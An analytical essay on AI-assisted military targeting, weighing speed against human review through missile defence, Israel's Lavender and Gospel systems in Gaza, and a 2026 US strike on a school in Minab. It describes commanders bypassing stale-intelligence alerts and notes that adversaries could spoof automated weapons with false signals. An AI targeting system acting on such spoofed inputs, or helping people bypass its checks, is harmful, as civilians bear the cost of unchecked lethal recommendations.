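In missile defence, a crew must decide whether to fire before the incoming missile arrives. If a real anti-radiation missile is a minute away, a crew still checking after that minute will lose their radar and perhaps their lives. Because inaction has immediate consequences, even people who worry about automation accept some automatic defences. Davidovic argues that if a ship's self-defence system works better without a person in the loop, it is very hard to justify adding one for the sake of safety.

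In a planned strike campaign, the attacker largely sets the deadline. A warehouse on the target list this morning will usually still be there tonight, and if a reviewer needs another hour, the aircraft usually attacks something else first. A reviewer with a queue on the screen and a commander asking for results may feel the same pressure as a Patriot crew, but the commander can relieve that pressure by changing the schedule.

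Even when a military is on the offensive, the enemy sometimes controls at least part of the timetable. Surprise matters in the opening hours of a war, because leaders hide and aircraft disperse once the first bombs fall. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes, and troops under fire can't wait for a second satellite pass.

Earlier decisions, usually made by other people, can also affect how long an operator has to respond to an enemy and how hard the decision is. Crowe noted that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew more time to think, and that operating close to an airfield takes much of that time away. In Kuwait, the people who planned the routes for returning aircraft had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles would have spared the Patriot crew the decision.

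### The case for removing human approval

The strategic argument for speed starts with an opponent who has already removed human approval. Suppose two forces detect each other at the same moment. One fires as soon as its software classifies the target, while the other waits for an officer. The automated force shoots first and may destroy the other's weapons before they fire. Human review can then be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage", in the words of the article in The Cipher Brief, and a country that insists on it is relying on its enemies to do the same.

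The article's best figures come from computer security. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell from about a year in 2021 to a month in 2025 and less than a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to approve each repair may be attacked before the repair is made. The figures show how quickly automation can shorten a deadline, but they apply only partly to air strikes because a bad software patch, unlike an air strike, can usually be reversed. The article does not call for a rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

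Delay can also cost lives. A launcher that escapes during a check may fire at a city an hour later, so a careful review can spare the people near one suspected target and expose others elsewhere. A rough formula shows when the check is worth its delay. Let *q* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *c* the share of errors the check catches and *H* the number of people a mistaken strike kills. Let *e* be the share of genuine launchers that escape during the check and *L* the number of people each escaped launcher goes on to kill. On average, the check saves more lives than it costs if:

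*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *e* × *L*

Suppose that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, a human check catches 80 percent of the errors, and a mistaken strike kills 10 people. The check then saves 0.8 lives per target. If half the genuine launchers escape during the check and each kills four people, the delay leads to 1.8 deaths per target, and the force would save more people by striking at once. If missile defences stop most of what the launchers fire, so that each escaped launcher kills only one person on average, the delay leads to 0.45 deaths and the check saves more lives than it loses. A bridge can't escape, so delaying a strike on one leads to almost no deaths. These numbers are invented, and commanders rarely know any of the real values well, but whether the check saves lives overall depends on how many targets can escape and what they do next.

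Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, go further and argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human approval will make decisions worse in high-intensity war. Their title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths, blouses and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt run faster.

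Hill and Gerras expect something similar in a headquarters, where sensors and autonomous weapons will require more decisions than people can make. Officers will not want to give up, and colleagues who could help will be just as overloaded, so the officers will improvise. They may approve many recommendations at once, and so know less about what they have approved. They may also defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission, for example to make it handle more cases by itself or show them less information. Each shortcut clears the backlog but makes the system less predictable, while the armed force continues to claim that a person is in control.

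They conclude that lethal AI without human intervention is probably inevitable. They also suggest that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using a tool built only to support decisions. They do not test this suggestion, which assumes that designers can specify those risks well enough for the machine to recognise them in combat.

Their account of how people behave under pressure is more convincing than their conclusion. The standby arrangement in 2003 was roughly the kind of improvisation they describe, although commanders adopted it to slow the system down. Their conclusion is weaker because it assumes that officers can't control how fast targets arrive. That is often true in missile defence, but in a planned campaign someone on the same side chooses how many targets to nominate each day and how many reviewers to employ. If that person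 keeps raising the pace until the reviewers cheat on their checks, the evidence supports slowing down at least as much as it supports removing the reviewers.

### What speed can miss

Daniels doubts that acting early is always well timed, and also points out that people who talk of outpacing an opponent often assume that the opponent thinks like their own side and has similar information. A force gains little from going through extra rounds of Boyd's decision cycle while its enemy is waiting for something else, such as an election or the force running out of interceptors.

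An enemy can also exploit automatic reactions, especially predictable ones. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026), who is also at the Army War College, describes systems that act by themselves once their confidence passes a preset threshold. White warns that an opponent could feed such a system false signals to provoke the response it wants. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot accident, radar interference created a missile track by chance. An enemy who learned to create one deliberately could make a battery waste its interceptors or fire on its own side's aircraft.

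Two automated systems reacting to each other create a further risk. White's example is the stock market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped erase roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a faulty prediction on one side could trigger an automatic response, which could trigger another before any leader knew that fighting had begun. Share prices largely recovered that afternoon, but a mistaken exchange of missiles would cause deaths that could not be reversed.

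A 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND, cited by Daniels, provides some evidence for this beyond the analogy. The speed of machine decisions led to quicker escalation and weakened deterrence, and the machines responded less well than people to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. One wargame can't show how likely such a spiral is, because its results depend on its designers' assumptions, but it does show that something that gives each side an advantage on its own can leave both worse off.

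This weakens the claim that a country must match an opponent who removes human approval. Matching makes sense in the last seconds of defence against incoming missiles, when hesitation means being hit and a false alarm often wastes only an interceptor, though one over Kuwait killed two people. But a mistaken strike on another country's territory may start or widen a war. White therefore wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting.

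### Did rapid striking succeed against Iran?

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest recent case of rapid AI-assisted strikes. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The targets included the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

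The strategic results look poor. In June, Turse (2026) judged in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Days later, in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, Turse described terms for ending the war that left the Strait of Hormuz open but brought no nuclear deal. But by late November, O'Connor writes, few oil tankers dared to use the strait, Khamenei's son was leading Iran, and Iranian forces were still attacking American troops in the region. Arquilla (2026) concludes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed yet again, even with the help of AI.

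Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Targeting software produces targets efficiently, but destroying them may not make an enemy give in. In July, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, Admiral Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", but the war continued.

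An exhausted target list also suggests the attackers had more time for review than the opening pace implied. At 30 minutes each, reviewing all 13,000 targets from the first month would take 6,500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 40 analysts. Some targets were fleeting and others depended on surprise, so a slower campaign would have missed some of them. But if the force was going to run short of targets by July, striking the fixed ones a few days sooner can't have gained it much, unless destroying them early prevented Iranian attacks.

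The war is nevertheless a weak test of the case for speed, because nobody can observe the same war fought more slowly. Faster strikes may have destroyed launchers that would have killed many people, and a slower campaign might have ended just as badly or worse. The United States also failed to get decisive results in Vietnam and Afghanistan without these tools, which suggests that the difficulty of the political goals explains the outcome better than the software does. Even a clear victory would have been weak evidence for speed, because American and Israeli air power might have won at half the pace.

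Advocates of speed worry most about a rival with comparable technology that lets its machines fire first. Iran was not that rival, and O'Connor's account describes no such contest. The war does count against the cruder belief that hitting enough targets quickly will by itself bring victory. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* treats the acceleration as proven, but argues that analysts still have to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

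## Gaza: testimony about reviews of 20 seconds

The best-known account of very short target reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. It concerns two programs. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures militants may be using. Lavender, according to officers who used it, marks people. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) counts four digital tools in all, including one that notifies soldiers when to attack.

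### What six officers described

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools. The officers said Lavender learns what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have in common, and rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Anyone who scores above a cut-off becomes a potential target. A 2021 book by an Israeli intelligence commander, writing under a pen name, suggests signs such software might look for, such as frequent changes of phone or address, or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a targeted man entered his family's home.

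In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member and find out where he lived and when he was there. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior men before the war and did not know who they were. His account is hard to reconcile with *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, which says Israel's intelligence on Gaza was as near perfect as modern combat allows.

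For about two weeks Lavender was only an aid. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army responded by authorising officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. Officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. The sources said the army essentially asked them to treat a marking as an order. At its peak the list held 37,000 people.

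One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. People in Gaza often changed phones during the war, and this check might catch the error if a fighter's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to a male friend. It would also miss most of the other errors the sources listed, which involved police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a fighter's name and nickname.

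Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant.

### How much time the short check saved

Reviewing 37,000 cases at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At 30 minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, which is 90 times as long. A large army could still manage that, since about 55 analysts working eight hours every day would finish in six weeks, roughly the time between the start of the war and the ceasefire of late November 2023. The army would not have had to review all 37,000, because they were potential targets and it did not strike them all. But the old procedure may have taken longer than 30 minutes, since the officers called it complex and lengthy.

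An officer quoted by the Guardian, as cited in UPI (2024), describes spending 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day. At that rate, 50 targets would take less than 17 minutes. Even if other duties filled half of an eight-hour shift, the officer would have had almost five minutes for each target. The number of targets alone does not explain such short checks, and a likelier explanation is that the army had stopped asking for longer ones.

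### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

A claim that software is right 90 percent of the time can mean either that nine out of ten people it marks as fighters are fighters, or that it classifies nine out of ten of all the people it assesses correctly. In the second case, if fighters are rare, most of the people it marks can be non-fighters.

Suppose 2 percent of a hypothetical population of 100,000 are fighters, and a classifier correctly classifies 90 percent of the fighters and 90 percent of everyone else.

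| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Everyone | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,600 people it marks, or 15.5 percent, are fighters. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so a tenth of the civilians is far more people than nine-tenths of the fighters.

The 2 percent is plausible, since the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants in a territory of 2.3 million people. But this classifier would mark about 267,000 people, seven times the reported peak of 37,000, so Lavender cannot have performed as badly. According to Abraham, the army's sample also came from people the software had already selected, so the 90 percent is the share of those selections that the check found correct. That would mean about 3,700 errors among 37,000 marked people.

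Even that figure is doubtful. In a sample of several hundred, chance would usually shift the result by only a few percentage points. The definition of a Hamas affiliate matters more, because it is broader than membership of the group's military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker marked by the software as a correct result. If they checked the names against the same files the software used, they would also have missed any errors in those files.

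The cut-off changed too. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower cut-off, while superiors shouted for more. People just below the old cut-off are less likely to be fighters than people above it, so the result from the sample no longer applied. Suppose the original cut-off produced a list of 20,000 people that was 90 percent right, and the lower one added 17,000 who were only 60 percent right. The combined list would be 76 percent right and contain 8,800 errors, compared with 3,700 if it were still 90 percent right. A fresh sample would have revealed the drop in accuracy.

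### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects most of this account. In an April 2024 statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, it denied using AI that identifies terrorists "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes another passage, in which the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the IDF could attack. A military spokesman told reporters that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target.

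The weakest part of the reply is its denial that any Israeli system makes such predictions. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but people made the decisions. A later investigation carried by the NZ Herald also describes Lavender as scoring, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

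The claim about independent examination is harder to assess. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes the military's procedures. Under these procedures, neither a suggestion from the Gospel nor a person's presence in Lavender's database is enough to make a target. An analyst has to investigate, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the result. For the Gospel, the analyst examines the suggestion in light of the sources it came from, and consults others "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently satisfy that rule by rereading the machine's sources, without any independent evidence.

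The document describes what the regulations require, while the officers described what people did after the army relaxed its demands. Both accounts could be true if commanders let staff depart from the written procedure in the autumn of 2023. The document does not describe how practice changed in those weeks.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a 2024 article by the Washington Post reporter Elizabeth Dwoskin, and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. This corrects the popular claim that the machine imposed a 20-second deadline, but it does not refute the officer, who described a habit. The two explanations are compatible, because analysts have less reason to check the evidence behind a score if commanders accept it as good enough.

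The NZ Herald investigation describes an analyst vetting the software's recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target list, but this does not show how long the vetting takes. A former military leader credited image recognition with cutting a week's work to 30 minutes by spotting tiny changes in years of satellite pictures that suggested a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. Some of the speed therefore came from faster searching rather than shorter reviews.

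### New disclosures in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the IDF (2025) responded to a New York Times article about the first weeks of the war. It said many of the article's claims were inaccurate or lacked context, and stressed the urgency of repelling an invasion by thousands of militants. That urgency is a better explanation for haste on 7 October than for a decision two weeks later to stop requiring checks.

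Much more testimony came out in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One described hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. More time to gather information would not have saved anyone in those cases unless the rules, or his own judgement, had made him act on what he knew.

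The IDF first replied in a statement on 11 September, saying that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served at all. Two weeks later, a military official who had not seen the full film told i24NEWS (2026) that the interviewees had all worked in the first of seven stages and had no access to the rest. The two replies seem inconsistent, although the official might have inferred the interviewees' jobs from what they described.

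In the official's account, analysts first gather and compare intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer then verifies it and decides whether to designate a target. Planners choose the weapon and timing, lawyers review the plan, and a commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Staff check new surveillance or intelligence just before the strike, and another unit assesses the outcome. If all this happened every time, an analyst's 20-second look would be a small part of the process.

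Most of the later stages, however, would not catch a mistaken identity. A planner choosing a smaller bomb, or a lawyer weighing the value of killing a fighter, will usually assume that the man is a fighter. The second stage is the main safeguard against that error, and it works only if the second officer reads the underlying intelligence instead of relying on the first officer's summary.

The two sides also disagree about how many civilians the army was willing to kill. Two of Abraham's sources said in 2024 that it permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, where it had previously permitted none. They said it had on several occasions authorised more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the IDF's answer that its binding directives never automatically authorised a fixed number.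 The official who spoke to i24NEWS suggested that an interviewee had confused automatic authorisation with a threshold above which a higher command must sign off.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) refers to formulas for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but says the army never meant them to produce automatic approval. It is therefore fairly well supported that numerical limits existed, and the dispute is over how they worked. In practice, requiring higher approval above a threshold can come close to permitting strikes below it. If an officer can approve a strike expected to kill 19 civilians but has to ask a superior about 21, strikes just below the threshold will meet much less resistance.

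The same article reports an unusually direct acknowledgement that haste causes mistakes. During the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, a vehicle broke down in a Hamas-controlled area and the air force had minutes to protect the people inside. IDF sources said there were more mistakes affecting nearby civilians than there would have been if the operation had gone to plan. The rescue was an emergency in which the enemy set the deadline, which was not the case for most attacks on junior militants asleep at home.

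### What the testimony can establish

Both sides accept that Israel used Lavender and the Gospel, that the software helped staff handle far more intelligence, and that a person formally approved each strike. They disagree about whether Lavender's rating could in effect determine who was a target, whether analysts had to check the intelligence behind the rating, and how commanders applied the limits on civilian deaths.

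The officers' testimony is good evidence that very brief checks took place. Six people with first-hand experience gave compatible accounts, and those who defended the practice had little reason to invent its shortcuts. But the evidence comes from fewer sources than the amount of coverage suggests. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' reports are not independent. Abraham and Szor had also published some of the film's testimonies in earlier articles, so some of the six officers may be among the 24 soldiers.

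Testimony is much weaker evidence of how often reviews were this short. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, but colleagues may have spent ten minutes, and people who agree to speak to a critical journalist are not a random sample of Israeli intelligence. The IDF could reduce the uncertainty by publishing, without names, how long analysts had each file open before approving the target.

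The officers can only partly explain the causes. B. could report that superiors demanded more targets, but he may not have known why, or what safeguards other units applied. His account makes automation bias less necessary as an explanation, because officers told to treat a marking as an order can follow it without trusting the machine. Shereshevsky's team also found no such bias among Israeli personnel in its experiment.

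### Review time or policy

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the cause was political demand. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and learned that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. These events fit Daniel's argument, but the total does not show how many of the targets came from software, or how many the army would have found without it.

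A calculation with invented numbers shows why policy could matter more than review time. Suppose an army bombs the homes of 1,000 people from a list that is 90 percent right, and each bomb kills five bystanders. The strikes would kill 5,100 civilians, counting 5,000 bystanders and the 100 people wrongly marked. A perfect identity check would cancel the 100 wrong strikes and prevent 600 deaths, or 12 percent. Halving the number of bystanders killed per strike would prevent 2,500. If a lower cut-off had left the list only 76 percent right, the perfect check would prevent about 27 percent of the deaths, still fewer than halving the bystander deaths would.

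If the officers' account is broadly right, the army made the most consequential decisions in Gaza before analysts reviewed individual targets. It chose to target junior members, to attack them at home, to lower the cut-off when targets ran short and to accept many more civilian deaths. It also preferred unguided bombs for junior members because, as one officer put it, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". In an interview titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war.

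The army had stopped requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence. Longer reviews would have helped the thousands of people whom the software may have marked wrongly, and their families, only if the army had restored that requirement and let officers stop a strike because of what they found.

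## Iran, 2026: the strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the 24 hours that began on the morning of 28 February 2026, out of the 13,000 that O'Connor reports for the first month of the war on Iran. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Outsiders can follow the history of this target because satellite images document the building's past and officials, most of them anonymous, have described how it stayed on an American target list. The testimony from Gaza describes reviewers' habits but seldom lets outsiders follow a single target.

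### The pace of the strikes and Maven's part in it

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. That averages about 460 a day over twelve days, less than half the opening day's total if that total was all American. Israel counted 3,400 targets of its own.

Israel and the United States had time to find the opening day's targets in advance. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" before the war identifying sites and building lists. American planners had kept plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, and they added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. Reviewing each of the first day's targets for 30 minutes would have taken 500 hours, which would have fit within that preparation. It is unknown how many of the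 hours were spent checking targets rather than finding them.

Maven suggested and ranked targets during the planning and helped evaluate the strikes afterwards. Two people familiar with its use told The Washington Post that Maven, combined with the language model Claude, had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The attackers hit about the same number. Either they struck nearly everything the software proposed, or reporters have used one number for both the targets suggested and the targets hit.

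Speed is the benefit that officials describe most confidently. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' further claim that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) show that in 2013 the school building and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps stood in one compound. The Washington Post and outside experts dated a wall between them to 2015, and separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022 further walls went up around a neighbouring building that is now a medical clinic. The school may have kept some ties to the Guards' navy, but anyone with internet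 access could have seen that it was no longer inside the base.

At least one American analyst flagged changes to the building in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the US military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

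That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs it. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

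Each location in the database has a number and one agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The same person thought the volume of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts who work inside Central Command.

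Accounts differ on what the Americans believed the building was. The Los Angeles Times report describes a naval facility. One of the Post's sources said it was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. A third recalled "some confusion" after the strike about why the building was on the list.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were all in place. If the date is right, the imagery already showed signs of civilian use, and either nobody opened it or the person who did was not looking for them. Newer imagery would have helped only if someone had examined it more carefully.

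### The warnings and the vetting

The software that staff use to develop targets had alerts for intelligence that was out of date and needed checking again. Senior commanders bypassed those alerts and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the mistake. The New Arab reports that analysts had been unable to update everything before the strikes began.

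An alert of this kind means only that a record is old, not that the building is a school. Its value depends on how many other targets carried the same alert, and nobody has published that number. If 50 of the first 1,000 targets had one, ignoring it would be hard to excuse, but if 900 did, the alerts would have given staff little help in deciding where to look first, although they would still have shown that most of the list needed work.

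Target vetting should have caught an old record. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 manual requires vetting, but the Los Angeles Times report describes it as optional under current doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told that newspaper it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. A target that passed vetting in 2012 could still have counted as vetted in 2026, even though both its record and its approval were out of date.

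Lawyers also review American targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. It is not publicly known who approved this one. As in Gaza, the lawyers would probably have assumed the target's label was correct. Two Israeli officials said nobody had cross-checked the target with Israel's military, which might have had information of its own.

There was one more opportunity, on the morning of the strike, to see that the building was in use. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father of two boys at the school, told the newspaper that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting by the front door when the first missile hit. Both his sons died. By his account, other parents were arriving when the school was attacked, and a camera overhead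 could have shown them.

### Counting the dead

Three news outlets cite Iranian state media for different death tolls: CNN reports 182 (168 children and 14 adults); AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports 168, most of them children; and the Post reports at least 175. American reports have ranged from 165 in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) to about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

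Counts by outside investigators are lower and agree more closely. Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy beside it, as of its last update in October. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which leaves about 156 at the school. O'Connor also gives 156, including 120 children. These later figures are probably more accurate than the early ones, but there is still no final count.

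### Did Maven recommend the building?

Public statements about the software's role seem to contradict each other. The Washington Post writes that Maven identified the targets for the American operation, which, taken literally, includes the school. In the same article, a former senior defence official warns against concluding that Maven or generative AI was involved, and says it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites officials who told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigators had named heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures.

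Palantir declined to comment in March. By September it was saying there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to the news site The Next Web. Admiral Cooper and the Pentagon say that humans always make the final decision.

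Most of these statements can be true together. Suppose the old entry for the compound sat in the database for more than ten years, Maven imported it with thousands of others, attached coordinates and ranked it, and an officer approved it. The software would then have recommended the school without malfunctioning, because it would have passed on the label correctly. Palantir's denial concerns fault and doesn't address whether Maven put the building on the list or moved it up. Cooper's statement would be true even if the officer only glanced at the screen.

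Knowing how high Maven ranked the building, and whether the officer who approved the target saw the age of the intelligence on the same screen as the recommendation, would narrow the dispute. A high rank may have brought an old entry into the first day's strikes that human planners would have left for later. Human Rights Watch (2026) demanded in March that no targeting decision rest solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations, though no public evidence shows that the decision to strike the school did.

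Errors of this type happened before the software existed. The Los Angeles Times found that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its previous address. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

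### The investigations

The American military soon knew that it had probably hit the school. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. In July AP (2026) quoted an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. President Trump nevertheless suggested on 9 March that Iran might have fired the missile, a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Two days later, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described preliminary military findings that contradicted him.

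The third stage of a damage assessment is the most likely to show that the target itself was wrong, because analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence again. By early July, nobody had ordered this stage for Minab. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One of them said the Pentagon was in "damage control" because a DIA assessment a year earlier had undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A US official said instead that the formal investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

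A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a first version to Central Command in April. Central Command kept it. The same official said the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. Cooper said in May that the work was "coming to an end". Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. The report had been nearly finished for months by then, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished on 26 November.

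Secrecy also makes mistakes easier to repeat in a fast campaign. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, while other commanders kept choosing targets in Iran from the same databases. At several hundred targets a day, a force that does not share the cause of a mistake has many chances to repeat it within a week.

The UN mission, a group of independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appointed in 2022, published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which ruled out a stray missile or blast damage from an attack on the base next door. It also called the school "clearly identifiable" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report, which also covers abuses by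 the Iranian government, draws on satellite images, photographs, video and interviews with 73 people. The US government did not answer the experts' requests for information and meetings. Central Command denies that it carried out the Lamerd strike.

The finding about the point of impact fits the statement by the Post's source that the building itself was an approved target. It fits less well with the idea that the missile was meant for a nearby arms depot. It does not show that anyone involved knew the building was a school, and no source has said that anyone did.

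### Old data, haste, software or lost staff

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. Satellite images confirm it without relying on officials, and every detailed account of the investigation includes it. The strike would probably not have happened if the database had listed the site as a school. But the military's software warned that records were out of date, so the old entry alone can't explain why the strike went ahead.

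Haste could explain that. The evidence for this comes mainly from CNN's sources, with some support from the officials who mentioned compressed timelines to Bloomberg. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned more generally that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). However, staff had years in peacetime to correct the entry and reviewed the building several times without doing so, which is evidence against haste as the main cause.

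The evidence for over-reliance on AI is weaker. The public accounts list it as a failure but don't specify who relied on which output, or what that person would otherwise have done. The software may have contributed to the mistake indirectly, even if it never recommended the school. Software that can process thousands of targets makes it possible to plan an opening day with 1,000 of them, and the people who maintain the records may then have more entries to update than they can manage.

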